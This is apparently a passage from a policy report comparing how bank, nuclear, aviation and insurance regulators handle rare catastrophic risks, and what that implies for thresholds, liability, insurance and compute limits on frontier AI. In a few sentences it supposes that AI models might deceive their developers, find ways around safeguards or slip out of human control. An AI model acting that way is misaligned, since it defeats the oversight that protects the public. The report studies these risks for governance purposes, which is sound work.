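The US rule was still not final in early December 2026. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter dated 6 December, cited an official notice that the Board would vote on final rules on 10 December. Travis Hill, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, had told Congress that the agencies meant to finish before the end of the year. More than ten years after the Committee began its review, the largest American banks still had to calculate operational risk capital with their own models, even though the result hardly affected how much capital they held.

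### Where models survived

The Committee stopped letting banks' own operational risk models set the legal minimum. It did not tell banks to stop modelling.

The Basel rules still require each bank to assess how much capital it needs for all its risks, including those the minimum captures poorly. Many banks do this with loss distribution models and scenarios, which they also use to decide how much insurance to buy or which controls to improve. Supervisors review the assessment and can demand capital above the minimum. If the formula gives €270 million and a bank's own model gives €1 billion, the supervisor can ask what the model includes that the formula misses.

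A model error does less harm in this role because the formula sets the same minimum regardless of the model's estimate. A bank may still prefer a low estimate to avoid a demand for extra capital, but it has less to gain from one than it did under the AMA. It can also try several curves and show its board the full range of estimates, which was impossible when the rules required a single number.

Regulators also kept stress tests. The Federal Reserve sets out a hypothetical severe recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose in it, including operational losses, without estimating how likely the recession is. The results still help determine the capital buffer each bank must hold above the minimum. Because the Fed runs its own models on every bank, no bank can choose the method that suits it best. But supervisors' models can also give unstable results. On 30 September, the Federal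 Reserve (2026) finalised changes meant partly to make the capital requirements based on these tests less volatile.

Moore & Van Allen note that the US proposal would also require banks to keep an operational risk team, independent of the business lines, that collects and reports losses. But dropping the multiplier would remove the requirement for some of the detailed loss records that the 2023 version called for.

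Regulators still accept banks' models for some kinds of risk. The US proposal would let a trading desk, with its supervisor's approval, use its own model to set capital for market risk. The desk would have to compare the model's predictions with actual trading results and show that the model explains its daily gains and losses. *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from another of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), describes a new standardised method as "a credible fallback" for market risk. With results from every trading day, a supervisor can detect a badly wrong model within a few years, but the same check on a once-in-a-thousand-years operational loss would take many centuries.

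## Why do nuclear and aviation regulators use numerical safety targets?

Nuclear and aviation regulators, like bank regulators, set numbers for disasters so rare that the numbers cannot be checked against experience, but they have kept theirs for decades. One reason is that engineers have better evidence about pumps and engines than banks had about fraud and lawsuits. Another is that these regulators rely less on the numbers. A US reactor needs more than a low calculated risk to get its licence, and an airliner must also pass tests that do not involve probability.

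### The first estimates of reactor risk

American nuclear regulators at first required each plant to survive a list of "credible" accidents, such as the rupture of a major cooling pipe, without calculating probabilities. Early attempts to calculate the odds of worse accidents went badly. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) describes a contractor's 1960s estimate that put the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before an accident. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, blamed the error on failures with a shared cause, which nobody knew how to estimate.

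In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, to try again. He proposed calculating the probabilities of many chains of component failures and combining them into one estimate, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. His team used event trees, which start from a mishap and branch according to whether each safety system works, and fault trees, which trace a safety system's failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, this route leads to a melted core once in 100,000 years. Adding up all the routes gives the total meltdown frequency.

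The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the new regulator, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) and a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year. It described its accident probabilities as accurate to within a factor of about five.

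By then, American reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record rules out only core melt rates above 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The estimate of 1 in 20,000 therefore relied almost entirely on data about individual parts and on how the team combined those data.

### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The panel could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure the team had greatly understated their margin of error. It blamed thin data, doubtful statistics and the lack of a way to quantify failures with a shared cause. Bartel adds that the team had studied only two reactors.

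In a January 1979 policy statement, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. But it supported wider use of the method and expected its staff to keep using the parts of the study supported by adequate data.

The Basel Committee later had similar complaints about banks' models and removed the models from the minimum capital rules. A capital requirement needs a single total, and the NRC had stopped trusting that kind of figure. Reactor engineers could still use the estimates for individual components to identify which pumps or valves to worry about.

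Two months after the policy statement, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water slowly drained away. Operators, misled by their instruments, shut off pumps they needed. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks mattered more.

SaferAI, whose cyber models also multiply many small estimates, relies heavily on this history. Its *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that the early reactor estimates were poor but useful because they forced people to write down assumptions that others could challenge, let the NRC set numerical benchmarks, and drew attention to small mishaps before Three Mile Island.

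The argument about small mishaps is good, but SaferAI overstates it by saying that the accident unfolded through "precisely these mechanisms". Bartel notes that the team had studied a different manufacturer's reactor and had not identified a sequence in which operators switch off the pumps. For more than three years, the NRC also endorsed a public summary that described reactors as far safer than most other hazards, with much more confidence than the calculations justified. A rough estimate can help engineers find weak points but still mislead people about whether the whole system is safe.

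### Choosing a tolerable risk

The study's team had declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. The NRC took up that question after Three Mile Island, and its advisers proposed trial limits in 1980. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes several approaches they took.

The advisers based one proposal on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant kills an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, so they proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than two. They also suggested that nuclear plants should keep making safety improvements that cost up to $1 million per cancer death prevented, or $5 million per early death prevented. To give large accidents extra weight, they raised the number of early deaths to the power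 1.2, so that one accident with 1,000 deaths counted as much as about 4,000 accidents that each killed one person.

The policy that the NRC adopted in 1986 is simpler. It says that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and that their risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. To measure this, the NRC compared reactors with everyday dangers:

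- For people within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other causes of cancer.

The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated an American's chance of dying in any kind of accident at 1 in 1,600 a year. The first limit is a thousandth of that, or 1 in 1.6 million a year.

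The NRC chose 0.1% by judgement rather than calculation. It thought this was low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry, though it added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters had preferred 1%. The NRC also used judgement to choose the area over which to average the cancer risk. An earlier version included everyone within 50 miles, which would have lowered the average because most of those people live too far away to receive a large dose.

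Applying the 0.1% rule to AI would be a mistake because it limits the risk to each person without accounting for how many people die together. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 1% of the population, with everyone equally exposed. Limiting each person's annual risk of death to 1 in 1.6 million would allow such a catastrophe once every 16,000 years on average. In the United States, it would kill more than three million people, and few people would accept that risk from a single industry.

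The NRC also left sabotage out of its goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk, and said it would keep that risk very low by other means. Deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers that people want an AI threshold to cover.

Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these limits, British practice is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Two limits suit uncertain estimates better than one, because a small change in the estimate does not turn a pass into a failure.

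People can push to weaken any of these limits once it becomes inconvenient. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) examines proposals to relax long-established nuclear safety thresholds so that companies can build plants faster to support AI.

### The benchmark of 1 in 10,000

To calculate deaths near a plant, an analyst has to model the weather, the evacuation and the spread of radiation. Core damage is easier to estimate because it depends mostly on the plant. In 1982 the NRC proposed that a large-scale core melt should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. It dropped this figure from its 1986 policy, then endorsed it in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". If the containment building fails in no more than one core melt in ten, a large release of radiation happens less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

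In the same 1990 decision, the NRC said estimates were still too uncertain for such numbers to serve as licensing requirements. Its staff use the numbers mainly to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough and whether a new rule is worth its cost. For example, a change that lowers a plant's core damage frequency by 1 in 10,000 a year clearly counts as a substantial improvement. Koessler and colleagues would give AI risk thresholds a similar, indirect role.

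The NRC had less success with another guideline, that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Its staff tried for years to define a large release but gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health goals. The AI frameworks and laws have the opposite gap, since they define how severe a catastrophe is without setting a maximum probability.

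Estimates of reactor risk can vary as much as banks' estimates did. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, compared two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which have the same reactor design and owner. In the first calculations, Watts Bar was 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident. After revisions, it was twice as likely. The variation matters less than it did for banks, because neither plant's licence depended on its total estimated risk.

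### One in a billion flight-hours

The aviation target described earlier, one in a billion per flight-hour, applies separately to each kind of failure that could bring a plane down. Regulators derived it from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. For new aircraft, regulators therefore wanted system failures to cause no more than one serious accident in 10 million hours. They assumed an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, an arbitrary round number, and divided the allowance equally among them.

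Nobody can test a new aircraft against this target directly. By the rule of three, that would require three billion flight-hours without the failure, or about 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 planes each flying 3,000 hours a year. But engineers can test individual systems. If two independent systems can each keep the plane in the air, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which meets the target. Engineers can check each system with about 300,000 failure-free hours of testing.

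The calculation works only if the failures are independent. If one failure in 100 disables both systems, the plane loses both about once in 10 million hours and misses the target by a factor of 100.

Regulators therefore add requirements that apply however unlikely an accident is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) gives the example that an airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. A reactor's emergency cooling must cope with a major pipe break even if the most important backup also fails. Such rules protect the public when the probability estimate is wrong, but only against the accidents they cover. The US Navy goes further and does not accept probability estimates as evidence that a submarine's hull is safe, because nobody can verify them.

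### Where the estimates failed

American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years when the core melted at Three Mile Island. At the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt by then was about 2%. At five times that rate, the top of the study's range, it was about 10%. The accident suggested that the estimate was too low, but one event isn't enough to prove it.

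Even a much longer record does not show whether reactors meet the benchmark. The United States now has roughly 5,000 reactor-years of experience and one core melt at a commercial plant of this type. That is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year, which includes the benchmark but also rates eleven times worse.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the NRC's benchmark rate of one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years, about two cores should have melted. Five melted in the three best-known accidents alone: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If each core fails independently, the chance of five or more melting is about 5%. But three separate accidents would not be unusual where two were expected. Chernobyl was also a Soviet design, which the NRC's benchmark did not cover.

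Bartel describes how emergency power at Fukushima in 2011 was available after the earthquake until a tsunami disabled it and other vital systems, and three cores melted. Backups offer little protection against an event that can disable all of them at once. Suppose a plant has three emergency generators that each fail one time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a flood disables all three once in 1,000 years while the power lines are also down, the plant loses power once in 1,000 years, however reliable the generators are. For this reason, Paté-Cornell (2025) insists in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that analysts model such external events explicitly.

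The Boeing 737 MAX failed because Boeing misjudged how pilots would respond to a software error. Boeing had added software that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The company's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a mistaken activation, so Boeing classed one in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic. Under that classification, the failure was allowed up to once in 100,000 flight-hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and the software could act on a single sensor.

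Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. In October 2018 and March 2019, crews facing several alarms at once lost control, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The one-in-a-billion target did not help because Boeing never applied it to this failure. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by assuming that staff will notice and stop a misbehaving model in time, then testing them on only one clear alarm.

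### How AI compares

| What supports the numbers | Reactors | Airliners | Banks' operational risk | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that people can test separately | Pumps, valves, generators | Engines, sensors, controls | Some controls | Safeguards around the model, but hardly the model itself |
| Known theory of failure | Physics of heat and materials | Aerodynamics, metal fatigue | Little | Little |
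| Operating record | Decades, with few changes of design | Decades, with many flights every day | Often 10 to 15 years per bank | A few years, with frequent new models |
| Fixed requirements | Survive listed accidents | Survive listed failures | Minimum capital, basic controls | Few, mostly chosen by developers |
| Deliberate attacks | Outside the safety goals | Outside the failure target | Fraud is part of the loss data | Central to the risk |

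AI is closer to banking than to engineering on most of these conditions, and it meets several of them less well than banking does. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, explain why the engineering methods are hard to transfer. Training produces an AI model's inner workings, so the model has no components that engineers designed and can evaluate one by one. Its possible uses are too varied for anyone to list every credible accident. It may also find ways around a safety rule.

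At the AI Action Summit in 2025, experts from AI companies, government, and the nuclear and aviation industries discussed whether AI could have similar thresholds. According to the OECD's account, some participants objected that frontier AI's risks are hard to estimate because the technology is new, keeps changing, has little history of incidents and serves many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

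Rasmussen had a record of 200 reactor-years with no core melts, which is not obviously better than the evidence AI researchers have. But he could also use evidence about individual components from elsewhere. Paté-Cornell notes that early submarine reactors were the best source of experience for the first nuclear power plants. AI researchers have no comparable source for estimating how often a new model will deceive its developer.

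Reactors also changed slowly enough for the estimates to improve. In 1990 the NRC published a new study of five plants that drew on 15 more years of research and operation. SaferAI hopes that rough first estimates of AI risk will improve in the same way. Frontier models change too fast for that, so the hope is more plausible for the parts of a risk that outlast any one model, such as the number of criminal groups and how well hospitals protect their networks. In a discussion below its article, SaferAI agreed with a critic that loss of control is very different from the nuclear case.

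Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of the gravest AI risks must be zero, and they call for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe. Neither nuclear nor aviation regulators have achieved zero. The engine rule is still useful, even though it guarantees only that a plane can survive one particular failure. Developers could meet similar requirements for the systems around a model, such as OpenAI's 35-second limit for halting a job, without first proving the model itself safe. They would have to repeat the tests with each more capable model because a model, unlike a broken pipe in a reactor, might find a way around the safeguards.

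## Can AI developers hold capital or insurance against catastrophe?

Capital rules for banks depend on a few conditions that banks usually meet. Money can express the loss, which falls first on the bank and is small enough for the bank's own funds. The bank and the people it owes survive to settle the bill, and other banks don't suffer similar losses at the same moment. AI catastrophes fail most of these conditions:

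| Condition | Bank fraud | Large AI-enabled cyberattack | AI-assisted pandemic | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money can express the loss | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Not in the worst case |
| The loss falls first on the firm | Yes | No | No | No |
| The firm's funds can cover it | Usually | Sometimes | No | No |
| Firm and victims survive to settle | Usually | Mostly | Many victims don't | Perhaps neither |
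| Other firms escape similar losses | Usually | Often not | No | No |

Leeson's trading losses belonged to Barings as soon as he made them, but harm from an AI model falls first on other people. If criminals use a model to shut down a hundred hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer the loss, and the developer pays only if a court holds it responsible. If the attack costs $100 billion and a court assigns the developer 10% of the blame, the developer pays $10 billion. If courts never held developers responsible, a capital rule based on developers' own losses would require no capital for such attacks.

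Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most insurance any company has. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, whose investors might either put in more money or pull out. These judgements rest on 2025 finances, but the difference between the large companies and the start-ups probably remains.

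A pandemic could cost hundreds of times more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion. Such a figure depends on putting a price on deaths and lasting illness. If people permanently lost control of AI systems, money might not compensate anyone, and in the worst case nobody would survive to make a claim.

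The last condition matters because a failing firm needs a financially healthy rescuer. ING could buy Barings because ING had not suffered the same loss. A pandemic would hit insurers, investors and governments at the same time as the developer that needed their help.

### Losses beyond the 99.9% quantile

Even in banking, capital covers losses only up to a chosen point. The invented bank from earlier sections holds $1 billion, an amount that a single loss exceeds about once in 1,000 years. If losses follow a Pareto curve with tail index ξ, the average loss above any point is that point divided by 1 − ξ. The bank's tail index is 0.75, so its losses above $1 billion average $4 billion. The 99.9% rule could set the same $1 billion requirement for a bank with a tail index of 0.5, whose losses above that amount would average $2 billion, and for one with a tail index of 0.9, whose losses would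 average $10 billion.

When a $4 billion loss hits a bank with $1 billion in capital, the shareholders lose everything and $3 billion of the loss remains. Bondholders and other lenders lose money next, along with depositors with balances above the insured limit. The deposit insurance fund, which other banks pay for, protects the other depositors, and taxpayers sometimes step in. Most of these people chose to lend to the bank and earned interest for it, whereas the victims of an AI catastrophe may never have dealt with the developer.

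### Why a company may ignore losses larger than itself

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose only what they have invested in it. If a company is worth *W* and has a yearly chance *p* of causing damage *L*, its own expected yearly cost is *p* × min(*L*, *W*), even when courts hold it fully responsible.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year, so society should want it. But the company can't lose more than $50 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected losses by only $25 million a year, and an owner who cared only about money would not buy it.

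Forcing the company to hold more capital helps a little. If its owners had $100 billion at stake, the safeguard would save them $50 million a year, still far below its cost. They would need at least $400 billion at stake before the safeguard saved them as much as it cost.

Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay what a court might order. Trout first thought this was the main problem with AI developers' incentives, but he changed his mind. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He puts more weight on the race for market share, and on the way rivals benefit from safety research that another company paid for. He is probably right about a loss of $20 billion. But he chose that figure because insurers could feasibly cover it, and every developer is judgment-proof against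 a loss of several trillion.

### The cover a developer can buy

| Cover or loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI liability policy from Armilla | $25 million |
| AI liability policy from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | $50 million |
| What a few insurers might offer a frontier developer for catastrophe | A few hundred million dollars |
| Compulsory cover that Trout proposes | About $2 billion or more |
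| Most cover that any company has | No more than $20 billion |
| US health losses from COVID-19 | Over $10 trillion |

The policies from Armilla and AIUC appear in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers advertise cover mostly for everyday failures, such as a chatbot that invents facts or a model that infringes copyright. Leung and colleagues relied on public materials, so they can't say which claims insurers would pay.

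Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that they might charge 6% to 10% of the amount covered for catastrophe insurance. He expects too few sellers for anything much above $500 million. Trout works for AIUC, so he has an interest in the growth of this market, although he says the company did not fund the research.

Most businesses that use AI have had some accidental cover, because their older policies never mentioned AI and insurers could end up paying for losses they had not priced. Insurers are now starting to exclude those losses. Since January 2026, US insurers that use the industry's standard forms have been able to add a clause, written by the data company Verisk, that excludes claims "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for other kinds of liability policy. In November, Lucas (2026) reported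 in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to help insurers price AI risk, thinks insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it, according to Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*.

Insurers are excluding AI from policies before they have lost much money. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, pointed to "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". One of his colleagues argued that it will often be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. If an employee uses a chatbot to draft faulty instructions and a machine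 then injures someone, lawyers can argue for years over whether the injury arose out of AI.

Headlines overstate how much the new clauses change coverage for catastrophes. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies already exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. These policies also limit the payment for any single claim.

It is better for insurers to exclude a risk early than to discover it late. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then withdrew cover or raised its price so steeply that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout and colleagues describe how airlines and builders that needed insurance to operate or borrow had to stop work. They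 fear that an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion in lost output if insurers again withdrew cover all at once.

### Layers of cover, as in nuclear power

American power companies largely refused to build reactors until they could buy affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory and added government backing. Insurers then formed a pool to share the risk, now called American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident harms the public today, the pool pays roughly the first $500 million. All the country's reactor operators together pay up to about $13 billion more, regardless of which one had the accident. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, so a $100 billion accident would leave about $86.5 billion to the government, or to the victims if Congress did not pay.

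Trout and colleagues propose a similar tower for AI that would combine commercial insurance, a mutual insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop. They give no amounts for the layers. They think policies for businesses that use AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate, but they consider losses above $50 billion nearly uninsurable in conventional private markets. The paper has 37 authors, including employees of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and not all 37 endorse every claim.

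A mutual would have some advantages. It would return any surplus to its members instead of outside shareholders, and it could borrow engineers from the companies it insured. Each developer would have a financial reason to object if another took reckless risks. The mutual could also pay for safety research that no single company wants to fund alone.

Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to buy this cover, and it would have to include the catastrophes that insurers usually exclude. He would also forbid "pure captives", which are insurers that cover only the company that owns them, because he expects the largest developers would otherwise insure themselves, which would spread none of the risk. If developers failed to form a mutual, the government could force insurers to create a pool at a higher price.

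The nuclear comparison is weaker in two ways. The second layer spreads $13 billion over more than 90 reactors, or about $140 million each, while five AI developers would each have to contribute $2.6 billion to reach the same total. And Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the nuclear mutual that Trout and colleagues offer as a model, covers damage to its members' own plants and their costs during an outage, not harm to the public. Plant damage and outage costs meet the banking conditions much better than losses from an AI-assisted pandemic would.

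Nuclear insurers also inspect plants and charge more for those they think are riskier. Trout cites a 1981 study that used their premiums to infer a rate of about one serious accident every 400 reactor-years. The *Reactor Safety Study* had estimated one core melt every 20,000 reactor-years. He says a later analysis of actual incidents showed that the insurers were more accurate.

This is good evidence that the official estimate was too low, but weaker evidence that the insurers had a better method. American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by the time of Three Mile Island, so anyone could have reached the insurers' figure by dividing one accident by that total. At a constant rate of one core melt per 400 reactor-years, American commercial plants would have had about 12 by now, but they have had one. The difference may be because reactors have become safer, and because a premium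 also has to cover expenses and a margin for uncertainty.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors in a catastrophe bond put money into a trust before a disaster and earn more interest than they would on a safe bond. If a defined event happens, such as an earthquake above a certain magnitude, they lose some or all of the money, which goes toward paying for the damage. Because the money is already in the trust, the victims don't depend on a company that may have gone bankrupt.

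Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that catastrophe bonds could cover extreme AI risks that traditional insurance can't handle, and push developers towards stricter safety standards. The market is large enough to help but not to cover a true catastrophe. Insurers issued a record $23 billion of these bonds in 2025 for all dangers combined, according to Claims Journal's *Cat Bonds Linked to Wildfires Lose ‘Once Untouchable’ Status* (2025).

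Investors need a bond's payout to depend on an event that nobody can dispute. An earthquake has a magnitude, but Leung and colleagues note that there is no accepted equivalent for AI. A bond that pays out when a major model goes offline for a day could pay for an outage that caused little damage, and pay nothing if a model stayed online and caused large losses by giving bad advice. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, cite the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty software update crashed computers around the world, as an example of how a trigger can fail to match actual losses.

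The price of these bonds probably would not reveal the probability of a rare catastrophe, though some people hope it would. Investors who see a 5% chance each year of losing everything will want roughly five percentage points of extra interest, plus something for taking the risk. But a chance of 1 in 10,000 justifies only 0.01 percentage points, and 1 in 100,000 justifies 0.001. Investors would probably want at least a full point just for taking on a danger they don't understand, so the price could not show which of those two probabilities they believed. It also would not reflect the chance of human extinction, since investors would die whether or not they held the bonds.

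### When everyone depends on the same few models

Insurance works best when one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will exceed about $130 million in only about one year in 1,000.

Now suppose a third of the businesses rely on each of three AI models, and each model has a 1% chance a year of a fault that makes all its users claim. The insurer still expects to pay an average of $100 million a year, but in about 3% of years it must pay $3.3 billion or more. Its 99.9% quantile is now $3.3 billion, about 25 times as high as before. If the insurer's investors want an 8% return on the extra funds it must hold, the premium per business rises from about $10,000 to $36,000, before running costs.

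This is close to the real market. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind over 80% of deployments. Leung and colleagues call this dependence on a few suppliers the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI. They found no product that covers losses spreading across many insurers' customers at once, and they argue that no one would pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case.

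The example suggests that shared models make insurance much more expensive before they make it impossible. A business could still decide to pay $36,000. Cover becomes impossible when the worst case exceeds what insurers have. All US property and casualty insurers together have only about $1.1 trillion above what they expect to pay out, and they also need that money for hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

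Supporters of AI insurance accept much of this objection. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with the failure of a model's supplier. They hope better data and models of shared failures will eventually let insurers cover these losses. Leung and colleagues expect businesses to start by spreading their work over several suppliers. They expect pools, bonds and a government backstop to come later, if at all. A second supplier would help during an outage, but not if an attacker used a model to cause a pandemic, which would harm people whichever model was used.

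### A premium as a price on risk

A premium can give a developer a reason to reduce risk even when it can't cover the loss. In the earlier example, a developer had no financial reason to spend $200 million on a safeguard that would prevent $500 million of expected damage. If a regulator charged it a yearly fee equal to the expected damage, the fee would be $1 billion without the safeguard and $500 million with it, so the developer would buy the safeguard. It would not need to have $1 trillion, and the incentive would apply before anything went wrong.

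Trout (2024) proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government insure developers and charge them fees based on risk. It would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers, with a payment rule designed to reward honest answers. The fees would help fund safety research.

A fee also works better than a pass-or-fail limit when risk estimates are uncertain, because a small change in the estimate never turns approval into a ban. The fee can still be badly wrong, since an estimate that is three times too high makes the fee three times too high. Eight teams whose estimates ranged from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000 would set fees from $5 million to $500 million for the same $1 trillion catastrophe.

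A fee can reward a safeguard only if the people setting the fee can tell how much the safeguard helps. Trout concedes that insurers may struggle to price the technical risk of a particular AI company. They would probably charge by the company's size and the industries it serves, much as Basel's simplest formula based banks' capital requirements on gross income. That would discourage companies from expanding a dangerous business but would not reward them for running it more safely. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular protection, which requires less precision than pricing its risk. Cyber insurers already do this when they require a second login check besides a password.

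Trout believes insurers price rare risks competently once they recognise them. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums in claims that year. Insurers did much worse with dangers they had not considered, such as long business closures in a pandemic. He acknowledges that cyber insurers also stayed profitable by excluding or limiting catastrophic claims, so their record is weak evidence of how well they would price the catastrophes they do not cover.

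Insurers might charge a frontier developer 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year, but it is hard to infer the developer's risk from that premium. Insurers probably don't expect a full payout every 10 to 17 years, which is what the premium would imply if it reflected only the chance of one. Much of the premium covers their own uncertainty and the money they have to set aside and can't use elsewhere. A developer that halved its real risk might therefore see little change in its premium.

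Capital requirements work even less well as a price on risk. If shareholders' money costs a developer five percentage points more than borrowed money, holding an extra $10 billion of it costs $500 million a year. That gives the developer a strong reason to reduce risk only if doing so lowers the requirement. Otherwise, the requirement just acts as a tax on size.

Courts could also charge companies for catastrophic risk after a near miss. Trout and colleagues describe a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to increase punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. If one in 100 such incidents would lead to $1 trillion in damage, the company would owe an extra $10 billion for each incident. It would pay after an incident had revealed the danger but before a catastrophe could put it out of business. However, the court would have to estimate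 that probability, and companies would have a strong reason to hide near misses.

No fee for the risk of human extinction makes sense. US agencies typically value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, so the fee for a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing them would be $80 billion a year. Few companies could pay that, and no developer can show that its risk is as low as one in a million. The full fee would therefore amount to a ban, while a lower one would let companies impose the risk without paying for all of it.

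## What would a standardised approach to AI risk look like?

Basel's formula turns figures from a bank's accounts into a capital requirement, and a supervisor can repeat the calculation in minutes. For AI, regulators could standardise the computing power a developer uses, the tests its models take, the scenarios it analyses, the bands in which it reports probabilities, or the safeguards it must have. None of these is good in every respect:

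| Candidate | Can outsiders check it? | Can they compare developers? | Does it track risk? | Can developers game it? | How fast does it date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, with access to records | Yes | Weakly | Fairly easily | Within a few years |
| Common capability threshold | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, under identical test conditions | Partly | By training for the test | Often within a year |
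| Prescribed scenario and calculation | Mostly | Yes | For that scenario | By preparing for that scenario | Within a year or two |
| Probability bands | Hardly | Only if methods match | In principle | Easily | Slowly |
| Required safeguards | Yes, by testing them | Yes | Indirectly | By complying on paper | Varies by safeguard |

### Training compute

Compute is the closest equivalent in AI to the figures in a bank's accounts, because an inspector can read it from a developer's records. The EU's AI Act has a cut-off of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10<sup>26</sup>. According to Koessler and colleagues, the order required companies above that level to notify the government before development, report who held the model's weights, and share their safety test results. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained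 with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

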